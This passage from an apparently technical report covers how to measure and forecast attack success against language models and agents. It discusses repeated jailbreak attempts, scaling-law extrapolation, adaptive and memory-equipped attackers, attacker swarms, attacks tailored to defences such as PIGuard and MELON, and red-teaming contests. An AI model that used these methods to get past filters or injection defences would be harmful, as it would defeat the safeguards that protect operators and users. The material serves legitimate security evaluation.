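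A recommended check is to count the distinct responses to each request, divide by the number of attempts N, and report the median over all requests. A request scores 1/N if all its responses are identical and 1 if they all differ. After the repair, the median was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main experiments.

A low score can come from a strong defence rather than a broken test. A filter may return the same standard refusal to 100 different attack texts, and a model that refuses everything in nearly the same words also lowers the score. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a warning, because automatically discarding low-scoring results would throw out the strongest defences.

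A high count of distinct responses does not show that repeated attempts tested the filter in different ways. At temperature one, a model words almost every response differently, even if a filter in front of it has made the same decision 100 times. In the tests on Llama-3.1-8B with the filter in place, the attacker succeeded on 13 requests when every attempt used the same text and on 57 when the wording changed each time. A tester who sent only the fixed text would have greatly overrated the filter, and might not have noticed the error from the count of distinct responses.

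Even with the same number of distinct texts, some kinds of variation can succeed more often than others. Zhang and colleagues compared random spelling changes with paraphrases, using about 100 distinct texts per request for each. A filter built on the WildGuard classifier let at least one text through for 93 requests with the spelling changes and 67 with the paraphrases. Llama Guard 3 did so for 53 requests with the spelling changes and 86 with the paraphrases. Changes help an attacker only if they affect something the defence reacts to, so a tester who doesn't know the defence well should vary attempts in more than one way.

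For a fixed text, the agent's settings determine how much repeated attempts can help. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) tested 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. As temperature rose, the average success rate of a single attempt (ASR@1) stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the rates of individual prompts spread over many more values. Repetition doesn't help with a prompt that always fails or always succeeds, but it helps a great deal with one that succeeds 5% of the time. A tester should therefore use the temperature of the real product, since changing the temperature can change ASR@100 even when ASR@1 stays the same.

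### Calculating ASR@k from stored attempts

A tester who has stored M attempts per scenario does not need a new test for each smaller budget. Suppose c of the M attempts on a scenario succeeded. There are C(M, k) ways to choose k of the M attempts, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and C(M − c, k) of those choices contain only failures. The chance that a random choice of k attempts includes at least one success is therefore:

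1 − C(M − c, k) / C(M, k)

ASR@k is the average of this value over all scenarios. If a scenario has fewer than k failures, its value is 1, because any choice of k attempts must include a success.

Suppose the email assistant forwarded the private message in two of 200 attempts, and the tester wants ASR@50 for this scenario. The chance that a random 50 of those attempts include neither success is (150 × 149) / (200 × 199), or 56%, so the exact formula gives an ASR@50 of 44%. The simple formula, using the observed rate of 1%, gives 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the exact formula is right on average over many repetitions of the test, while the simple one is too low on average. The exact formula is still noisy when k is close to M, and at k = M it gives each scenario either 0 or 1. It therefore helps to store several times more attempts than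 the budget of interest.

If the attempts in the same log are put in random order, the attacker's first success comes on average at attempt (M + 1)/(c + 1), which is 67 for the email assistant. Zhang and colleagues report the median of this number over the requests that their attacks broke. On undefended Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both attacks broke roughly nine in ten requests or more within 100 attempts, but the median wait was under two attempts for the fixed template and at least 11 for the spelling changes.

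The formula requires the tester to fix M in advance. If a run ends at its first success, the log contains exactly one success, and the formula gives k/M, where M is now the attempt at which the run ended. For a scenario with a true success rate of 1%, the estimate of ASR@1 then averages about 4.7%, because runs that succeed early by chance give very high estimates. A tester who stops at the first success can avoid this bias by using the share of runs that succeeded within k attempts. Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success and then drew random samples from each request's record to estimate the curve, so their figure of 41% at 100 attempts may be somewhat too high. Their figure at the full 10,000 attempts does not have this problem.

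The judge's errors also accumulate as attempts increase. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless response in 1,000 as a success, about 10% of secure scenarios will appear broken after 100 attempts, and practically all will after 10,000. Zhang and colleagues gave two judges the same 10,000 stored responses from one test. The first judge counted 1.9% of attempts as successes, and the second counted 18%. At 100 attempts, the first judge counted 41 requests as broken, and the second counted 99. Hughes and colleagues had people review every response the judge flagged, but some false alarms had already ended runs early. This made the curves for a few models level off when more attempts might have succeeded.

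Some papers use k for the opposite measure, whether all k attempts succeed. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a jailbreak prompt as successful only if all k evaluations of it succeed, so the reported rate falls as k rises. A prompt that works half the time scores 99.9% at k = 10 if one success is enough and 0.1% if all ten must succeed. The stricter count measures how reliable a prompt is, which matters to someone who will publish it once, but it is little help in estimating how often an attacker who can retry will succeed. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, uses the formula C(c, k) / C(M, k) for the chance that all k trials succeed. If c counts the attempts the agent resisted, the result for each scenario equals one minus ASR@k.

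Whichever quantity a tester chooses, the stored attempts allow estimates only up to k = M. For a larger budget, the tester has to fit a curve and extend it.

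## Predicting success at budgets too large to run

Suppose a tester has made 100 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 40% of the scenarios. The tester needs to evaluate a claim about an attacker who gets 10,000 attempts per scenario. Running that many would cost $80,000 at 20 cents an attempt, so the tester would rather fit a curve to the 4,000 logged attempts and extend it. Several methods can do this for attackers who do not learn between attempts. Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from jailbreaks of chat models, most of which are small or have since been replaced, so applying the methods to current agents is a further extrapolation.

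### A straight line through the first thousand attempts

Hughes and colleagues noticed that the success rates in their jailbreaking tests came close to a simple formula, in which N is the number of attempts per request:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

The constant a sets the overall level and b sets how quickly success grows. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line:

log(−log(ASR@N)) = log(a) − b × log(N)

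Ordinary regression can therefore find a and b. The formula also implies that each tenfold increase in the budget multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor. If ASR is 30% at 100 attempts and 50% at 1,000, then −log(ASR) falls from 1.20 to 0.69 (using natural logarithms), so the factor is 0.58. Another tenfold increase brings the value to 0.40, which corresponds to an ASR of 67% at 10,000 attempts. One more gives 79% at 100,000.

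Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the line to the first 1,000 attempts and comparing its prediction with the measured result at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points, ranging from 2.5 for audio to 6.3 for images.

However, the forecasts were good for models with a low final success rate and consistently too low for models with a high one. On GPT-4o, success seemed to grow slightly faster than the formula allows. A tester who relies on the line may therefore underestimate the attacker's success rate. A thousand attempts per scenario is also already more than most agent tests include.

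### Why failures fall as a power of N

For a single scenario with a fixed success rate, the chance that all N attempts fail shrinks exponentially with N, but the average of this chance over scenarios of unequal difficulty shrinks more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average falls as a power of N if enough scenarios have very small success rates.

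Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the success rates of the scenarios follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The density at a success rate p is proportional to:

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

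A small α means that many scenarios have success rates close to zero. A large β means that few have rates close to one.

A scenario with success rate p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the density by this only raises the exponent of (1 − p) by N, so the result has the same form as a Beta density with β + N in place of β. The average over all scenarios is then a ratio of two normalising constants:

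1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

Here B is the beta function, the constant that makes a Beta density integrate to one. As N grows, this ratio approaches C × N^(−α), where C depends on α and β but not on N.

After N attempts, the attacker has probably succeeded in scenarios with success rates well above 1/N and failed in those with rates well below it. The share of a Beta distribution below a small value 1/N is proportional to (1/N)^α, so the share of unbroken scenarios also falls as (1/N)^α. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means risk grows rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite. When ASR is close to one, −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, so the formula of Hughes and colleagues describes the same curve, with b in place of α.

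The tester estimates α and β by counting the successes in each scenario and finding the values that make those counts most likely. A scenario with no success in 100 attempts might have a true success rate of zero, one in 1,000 or even one in 100, and this method allows for all of these. The simpler method of putting each observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N predicts that such a scenario will never produce a success, however large N is.

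SABER's most accurate version needs only α and the measured result at the small budget n:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

With an ASR@100 of 40% and an α of 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or about 70%. For 10,000 attempts, it is 85%. An α of 0.2 would lower the forecast for 10,000 to 76%, and an α of 0.4 would raise it to 90%. Feng and colleagues derive a confidence interval from the uncertainty in α, but they treat ASR@n as exact. With only 40 scenarios, a measured ASR@100 of 40% is uncertain by about 15 points either way as an estimate for similar scenarios.

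The same formula can also give the number of attempts needed for a target success rate. To succeed in 95% of scenarios in this example, the attacker would need 100 × (0.6/0.05)^(1/0.3) attempts per scenario, or about 400,000.

### How well SABER predicted 1,000 attempts

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 harmful requests that Hughes and colleagues used. They collected 10,000 attempts per request in each of 12 set-ups, which combined three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They then forecast ASR@1000 from 100 of those attempts, drawn at random, and compared the forecast with the value from the full data. SABER's average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method.

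That average includes some easy cases, such as a set-up where the attack succeeded on every request within 1,000 attempts and both methods predicted 100%. The hardest case for SABER was the attack with random spelling changes on GPT-4.1-mini, with a language model as judge. The true figure was 88.6%, SABER predicted 82.5%, and the simpler method predicted 67.0%. SABER's remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates, like those of Hughes and colleagues.

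The Beta assumption passed a statistical test in nine of the 12 set-ups. Feng and colleagues say the other three either had borderline results or included too many requests on which the attack almost always failed or almost always succeeded. Forecasts for those three were still fairly accurate, partly because anchoring the curve at a measured value corrects some of the mismatch.

Their results also help a tester divide a limited budget. With about 8,000 attempts in total, the average error was 2.27 points for 40 requests with 200 attempts each and 2.15 points for 159 requests with 50 attempts each. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, the best estimate of α came from about ten attempts on each of 1,000 scenarios. Few testers have 1,000 scenarios, but those who can add scenarios should usually do so before adding attempts.

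A more serious problem is that a Beta distribution contains no scenarios with a success rate of exactly zero, so the forecast always climbs towards 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of scenarios is unbreakable:

ASR@N = (1 − π) × (1 − C × N^(−α))

The attacker's success rate can then never exceed 1 − π. But 100 failed attempts look the same whether the true rate is zero or one in 100,000, so a small test can hardly estimate π. The tester would need another reason to believe that π is above zero, such as the agent lacking a tool the attack requires.

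### Power law, crossover or drift

Researchers disagree about whether failures really fall as a fixed power of N. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, find that a strong attack can add an exponential term:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

The constant ν corresponds to α, and μ depends on the safest prompts. If some prompts come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, μ is zero and the power law continues. If every prompt has at least some minimum chance of producing a harmful answer, μ is positive and the exponential term eventually dominates. With a minimum of one in 1,000 per attempt, for example, almost every prompt would produce a harmful answer within 10,000 attempts.

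Halder and colleagues saw the power law when they sampled answers to plain harmful requests. They saw the faster decline when they attacked weaker models, such as Llama-3.2-3B, by adding text from the automated attacks GCG or AutoDAN to the requests. They call this prompt injection, but this report calls it a jailbreak because the added text is part of the user's own request. A stronger model, which they name as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to the power law even under attack.

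*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) rejects the fixed exponent and proposes a different origin for the crossover. In its model, the logarithms of the success rates roughly follow a bell curve across requests. Very hard requests exist but become scarce faster than under any power law, so the exponent rises slowly as the budget grows.

Biroli tested this on two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 400 harmful requests and 10,000 randomly altered versions of each. Most alterations added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which requires access to the model, but a smaller test with spelling changes fitted the same statistical model. On the 7B model, the exponent rose from 0.49 at 100 attempts to 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000 under one judge. Under a stricter judge, the corresponding values were 0.24, 0.53 and 0.65. No single request accounted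 for most of the failures in this range, so one unusually hard request cannot explain the rise.

Biroli then fitted the curves to data with at most 100 versions per request and predicted the share of unbroken requests at up to 10,000 versions. The drifting curve was off by a factor of about 1.05 to 1.23 on average, depending on the model and judge. The Beta curve of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.25 to 1.95. If 10% of requests remain unbroken, the largest of these errors would give a prediction near 20%.

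This is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it does not show that the drifting curve can produce a forecast from few answers. Biroli's fit used 300 answers to each of 100 versions of a request. That is 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as in the run it predicted.

A rising exponent would also explain why forecasts by Hughes and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues tended to be too low. For the tester with an ASR@100 of 40%, the shapes lead to these forecasts:

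| Assumed shape beyond 100 attempts | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | ASR@100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 0.3 | 70% | 85% | 92% |
| Same exponent, no scenario harder than one in 10,000 | 73% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Exponent 0.3 at first, rising by 0.25 with each tenfold increase | 77% | 95% | 99.4% |
| Power law, but 30% of scenarios unbreakable | 55% | 62% | 66% |

(The rise of 0.25 is close to what Biroli measured on the 7B model. The last row keeps the exponent at 0.3 for the breakable scenarios.)

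The crossover and the drifting exponent predict nearly the same ASR at 10,000 attempts, so a tester cannot use ASR at that budget to tell them apart. A crossover means that no scenario's per-attempt success probability is below some minimum, and a budget several times the inverse of that minimum breaks them all. The drifting exponent implies no such minimum, so a larger set of scenarios would contain harder ones.

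Biroli argues that a crossover can appear because a test has a finite number of requests. Once the attacker has broken all but the hardest request, the rest of the curve describes only that request, whose chance of survival falls exponentially. When Biroli calculated the curve for random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential part began later for larger subsets. A tester can repeat this check on any log with enough scenarios. If the crossover moves as the tester adds scenarios, the size of the set is causing it. If it stays at the same budget, the agent probably has a real minimum success rate.

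The check does not settle the dispute with Halder and colleagues, because Biroli used random alterations and excluded GCG and AutoDAN from the model's scope. Each account could be right for different attacks. To find out, someone would have to run the GCG and AutoDAN tests on much larger sets of requests and keep attacking each request after its first success to measure its individual success rate.

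A judge's false alarms can also create a false minimum. One of Biroli's judges, Granite Guardian, flagged at least 90 of the 10,000 answers to each request on the 3B model, so no request looked very hard. Biroli then labelled a sample of 500 answers by hand. On the 20 hardest requests, Biroli could classify 97 answers that Granite alone had flagged, and only two of them were harmful. The apparent minimum therefore came mostly from Granite's false alarms. A person should check successes on the hardest scenarios before anyone fits a curve to them.

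Some of the disagreement about shape also comes from measuring budget in different units. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* measures budget by the attacker's compute instead of the number of attempts, and fits a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off.

### New prompts and repeated answers

Biroli's model also separates two ways to spend attempts. An attacker can send N different versions of a request, or sample M answers to the same version, or combine the two for a total of N × M attempts. For one request, the chance that all of them fail is:

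[average over versions of (1 − p)^M]^N

Here p is the success rate of a particular version. Suppose one in ten versions of an email to the assistant works 10% of the time and the others never work. The average success rate is 1%. The attacker can spend 100 attempts in several ways:

- 100 versions sent once each succeed at least once with 63% probability.
- Ten versions sent ten times each succeed with 49% probability.
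- One version sent 100 times succeeds with only 10% probability, because it is probably one of the useless ones.

For the same number of attempts, repeating a version of a prompt is never better, on average, than writing a new one. Repeating can still use less computing power, since a model can process a prompt once and then write several answers. By Biroli's estimates for the 3B model, if processing the prompt takes as much computing power as writing an answer, about four answers per version is the most efficient choice. New versions have no advantage if they all have the same success rate.

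Tests that mix the two kinds of attempt therefore give a curve that is hard to extend. A tester who sends 100 different emails once each learns how success grows with new emails. That is little help in predicting the success of a planted web page, where thousands of agents read the same text. To forecast that case, the tester has to choose several texts, send each one many times, and record which text produced each success. Biroli used up to 40 answers per version to forecast the result of 300, and the predictions were close.

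### The worst of many different queries

So far the question has been how many scenarios an attacker can break with more attempts at each. An operator may instead want to predict how bad the worst of 100,000 different queries will be after testing only 1,000. That depends on the most vulnerable queries, whereas ASR@N at large budgets depends mainly on the hard scenarios.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study this problem with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They estimate, for each query, the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They then convert it to a score:

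score = −log(−log(p))

Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores in a large sample fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer queries. Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log(p) for the worst query by the same factor.

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 different emails many times each. The one-in-100 email works on 0.01% of reads, and the one-in-1,000 email works on 0.1%. −log(p) falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so each tenfold increase in the number of emails multiplies it by about 0.75. Extending the line predicts that the best of 10,000 emails works about 0.6% of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 2%.

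In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested four models, all from 2024 or earlier, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. To save money, they calculated each tested model's probability of writing one specific harmful sentence instead of sampling answers. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

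The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of about 250 times. It also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. (Jones and colleagues call the baseline log-normal, but it is not the log-normal distribution in Biroli's model, which describes p itself.)

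The extreme-value method did even better at predicting how common highly vulnerable queries would be. When no query in the small test crossed a chosen threshold, the method's estimate of the share of queries that would cross it was off by a factor of about six or seven. The baseline's estimate was off by a factor of 2,000 or more, because this calculation turns a small error in the far tail into a very large one.

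The output of a specific sentence is a poor proxy for a successful jailbreak, so Jones and colleagues also sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. With 10,000 queries and 100 to 500 answers to each, predictions for the worst query were off by an average of 17 percentage points. The method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in three out of four cases. These predictions are useful for deciding where to look more closely, but they are too imprecise to support a claim that a rate is below 1%.

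The researchers also used the forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attacks. These choices were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true difference was more than a hundredfold. In this test the forecasts were slightly too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further.

Each line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query can change the result considerably. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model, and they did not test that case.

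### What a forecast covers

The fitted values are specific to a combination of attack, model and judge. In Feng and colleagues' tests, α for one attack with the same judge ranged from 0.16 against GPT-4.1-mini to 1.44 against Llama-3.1-8B. For the attack with random spelling changes on Llama, switching the judge lowered α from 0.81 to 0.54. When Biroli's two judges scored the same answers from the 3B model, the typical success rate differed between them by a factor of about 30. A tester who changes the agent's system prompt or the judge's instructions should collect new data and refit the curve.

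A forecast for a much larger budget depends most on the scenarios with no successes, which supply the least information. In the example at the start, all 100 attempts failed in 24 of the 40 scenarios. A forecast of 85% at 10,000 attempts implies at least one success in 18 of those 24. That prediction is based on the pattern among the easier scenarios and the assumed shape of the curve.

Leaving out requests with few successes raises the estimated success rate and makes forecasts less accurate. When Biroli estimated Llama-3.1-8B's parameters only from requests with at least three successes, the typical success rate was about 13%. Including the other requests as censored observations, which show only that the rate is low, reduced it to about 6%. This also improved the forecasts for both Qwen models under every judge.

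The tester can get better evidence about the 24 unbroken scenarios by giving each up to 900 more attempts, stopping at the first success. This would cost at most $4,320 and give a measured ASR@1000 to compare with the forecast of 70%. If the measured value is 78%, the exponent is probably rising, and if it is 55%, some scenarios may be unbreakable. A forecast for 10,000 attempts would then extrapolate by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

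Data from an old attack cannot predict the effect of a better one. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach an ASR of 74% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with random spelling changes alone, but 274 to reach the same rate when they also put a long series of examples of harmful compliance before each request. The early version of Shade never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, so a forecast based on it would have been zero at any budget, but the stronger version did succeed. A forecast should therefore name the attack and its version, and it no longer applies once a stronger attack appears.

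## Letting the attacker learn between attempts

The forecasts so far assume an attacker who ignores the results of earlier attempts. When a message to the email assistant fails, a real attacker will usually read the response before writing the next message. The attempts are then no longer independent, and the success rate can rise during a run.

Let h₁ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, h₂ the chance that the second succeeds if the first has failed, and so on. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then:

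ASR@k = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ)

If the attacker never learns and h, the chance that the next attempt succeeds, stays at 1%, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success. If h starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after every failure, that chance is 43%.

When the attacker learns between attempts, the tester can't use the formula for ASR@k that assumes k attempts are drawn at random from the log, because later attempts build on earlier ones. The tester has to use the share of runs that succeeded within k attempts instead, and has to repeat whole runs to find out how much of a result was luck.

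### Fifteen attempts with a memory

Jain and colleagues measured this kind of attacker on 21 scenarios. Eleven involve injected instructions and six involve leaks of private data or secrets. In one scenario, the agent decides whether a conference should accept a paper, and the attacker writes the author's reply to the reviewers. A program checks each output against the scenario's criterion. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, with five runs for each pairing in each scenario, 945 runs in total. The attacker saw its own earlier messages, the defender's responses and the program's feedback.

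The table gives the share of runs that succeeded within each budget. The last column divides the new successes since the row above by the approximate number of attempts made between the two budgets.

| Attempts allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All runs | Success per new attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
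| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 0.5% |

If attackers do not learn, the success rate per new attempt can only stay level or fall, because the easy scenarios drop out first. Here the rate rose about fivefold after the first attempt, too much to explain by chance. The later decline could have happened even if attackers kept learning, because the remaining scenarios were harder.

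The attack success rate was still rising at the cap of 15 attempts, so the rate measured there is not an upper limit. The cap also affects the models' ranking. Attackers had succeeded slightly more often against Opus than against GPT-5.4 after ten attempts, and slightly less often after 15, though both differences are small enough to be noise.

The choice of attacker mattered at least as much as the choice of defender. Opus succeeded in 16.8% of its runs as the attacker, Gemini in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. Jain and colleagues point out that some attacking models refuse to write certain attacks. A tester who uses such a model may therefore overrate every defender.

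### What memory adds on each side

Success rates could also rise after the first attempt because the attacker always opens with a cautious probe. To check this, Jain and colleagues compared attackers with memory to attackers that could not see their earlier messages or the responses. Each kind had 36 runs across three scenarios, with 15 attempts per run. The attackers with memory succeeded in 13 runs and those without it in none. Of the 13 successes, 11 were by Opus and two by GPT-5.4, which had 18 runs each, so memory seems to help a capable attacker most.

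This is strong evidence that memory helps the attacker, but it doesn't show why. An attacker with no memory in effect makes 15 first attempts and may write nearly the same message each time. Part of the gain could therefore come from avoiding repetition rather than from understanding the defender's responses. Testing a third group of attackers that can see their own earlier messages but not the responses would separate the two effects.

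Memory can also help the defender. In another experiment on three scenarios, Opus succeeded in 31 of 54 runs (57.4%) against defenders that started afresh each time, and in 17 of 54 (31.5%) against defenders that remembered the earlier exchanges. Most of the drop came from the scenario in which the agent extracts tasks from meeting notes, where successes fell from 13 of 18 to one. They fell from 13 to 11 in a scenario about a previous user's password and stayed at five in the paper-acceptance scenario.

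If the defender remembers earlier attempts, the 15 attempts become 15 turns of a single attempt. Opus had instructions written for fresh sessions in both conditions, so they described the defender incorrectly when it remembered. Correcting the description did not help, and Opus then succeeded in only eight of 54 runs. An attacker who can open a new session at will has good reason to do so, and a tester should allow new sessions unless the product prevents them.

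### Lessons carried from one scenario to the next

An attacker can also apply what worked in one scenario to the next. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 copies of an attacking model work on each scenario in eight teams of two. The copies shared notes and could look up the best attempts so far. Each copy could make 20 attempts, for a total of 320 per scenario. In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's task, such as a tool for logging blood pressure when the task was to book a tutor.

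The attackers could also consult a file of strategies. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, it succeeded within 150 attempts in 65% of scenarios if the file stayed empty, and in 95% if the file started empty and the system updated it after each success. With the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, updating the file raised the success rate from 9% to 39%. A fixed file prepared in advance from attacks on an older Gemini model gave success rates of only 66% for Argon and 27% for Flash.

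If the attacker carries lessons from one scenario to the next, the runs are not independent. The attacker is better prepared for later scenarios, so changing the order can change which attacks succeed. A tester who wants independent runs has to clear the attacker's file of lessons between scenarios. But an attacker who targets many users of the same assistant would keep such notes, so keeping the file may make the test more realistic.

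More feedback also helps the attacker. When the Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker could read the defender's private reasoning, its success rate rose from 27% to 39% against a copy of itself, and from 0% to 8% against Argon.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had been near zero, but the original tests had mostly used fixed lists of attacks or standard attack programs that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead chose an attack method for each defence and adjusted it to that defence's design. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

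One of their methods is an automated search in which a language model reads a selection of earlier attempts and their results, then writes new ones. A second model scores each attempt from 1 to 10, because a verdict of success or failure would not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The search can make up to 800 attempts per scenario, each a single query to the target. The table compares this search with a fixed attack on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks.

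| Model | Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard (screens for injections) | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | Training against injections | 5% | 96% | 37 |
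| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

The medians leave out scenarios that the search never broke, so they understate the effort for the harder targets. PIGuard did better than most, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

Knowing how the defence worked helped the attacker, separately from what it learned during the run. Against MELON on Llama-3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without this knowledge and in 95% with full knowledge. If a tester withholds the design from the attacker, the measured robustness therefore depends partly on the developer keeping the design secret.

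An attacker designed to learn may still fail to learn. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way of training agents to resist injections, describes runs with an automated attacker whose reward stayed at zero against most of the defended models. The attacker had no signal to tell better attempts from worse ones, and the researchers did not count its failure as evidence of robustness. A tester should check whether an attacker's scores improve during its runs before calling the test adaptive.

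### Two defences that held

Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text. Their attack would have been certain to fail against these in most of the scenarios they had selected. They add that such defences suit only some tasks, since an agent often needs to read a message to know what to do next. The 12 defences they broke therefore do not represent every kind.

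*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of permissions outside the agent. A language model writes and updates the permissions, and the researchers designed an attack to mislead that model. A standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% of the time with Progent. The attack designed to mislead the model did no better against Progent, succeeding 2.6% of the time.

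This is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a persistent attacker. The adapted attack was a single handwritten template, tailored to the defence's design but not revised after failed attempts. Disguising the harmful action may also have made the agent less likely to carry it out, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and only eight user tasks in each of three groups. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

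*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence about persistence. Its attacker revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds while trying to extract secrets, and it eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. But a filter written in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A filter like this works for a secret the developer can specify in advance, such as a password, but it would not stop the email assistant from deleting a calendar entry.

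### Pooling several attackers

Attackers differ in what they find, so a tester may want to use more than one. Jain and colleagues counted the distinct successful messages against each defender. The best single attacker found 15 against Opus, 16 against GPT-5.4 and 24 against Gemini. All three attackers together found 25, 30 and 53, or 1.7 to 2.2 times as many, with three times the budget.

That gain is weak evidence that variety helps. No two successful messages were identical, so the pooled totals are exactly the sums of the three attackers' separate totals. One attacker with three times the budget might have found even more, but Jain and colleagues did not run that comparison.

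Counting broken scenarios is more informative. Against Opus, the best single attacker broke seven scenarios, and the other two added none. Pooling all three attackers raised the count from eight to nine against GPT-5.4 and from nine to 12 against Gemini. Some of these additions probably needed a different attacker. In a game scenario where the agent plays a merchant, Opus as the attacker failed against GPT-5.4 in all five runs of the main experiment and in 15 later ones, while GPT-5.4 succeeded against itself in three runs out of five. A tester with a fixed budget could start by giving each attacker a few runs per scenario, then give the remaining runs to the attackers that break new scenarios.

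Pooling people's results can make a group look much stronger than any of its members. Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with contest participants on the same 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. But only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored below the search. The search also had only one run per scenario, while up to several hundred people made independent attempts. Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would improve the search's result considerably.

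### Public competitions

Large contests combine pooling with learning, since participants can refine their attacks for weeks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes Gray Swan's challenge of March and April 2025, the source of the ART benchmark. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios. Just over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. But participants eventually made every model violate every policy they targeted, which an operator could not have learned from the success rate alone.

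Participants in Gray Swan's prompt injection arena of late 2025, the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, also broke every model, but not in every scenario. The figures for the strongest and weakest models show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts received | 12,000 | 19,600 |
| Success per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% |
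| Scenarios broken | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Broken at least once | Yes | Yes |

The gap is 17-fold by attempts, less than threefold by scenarios, and zero by the question of whether anyone ever succeeded.

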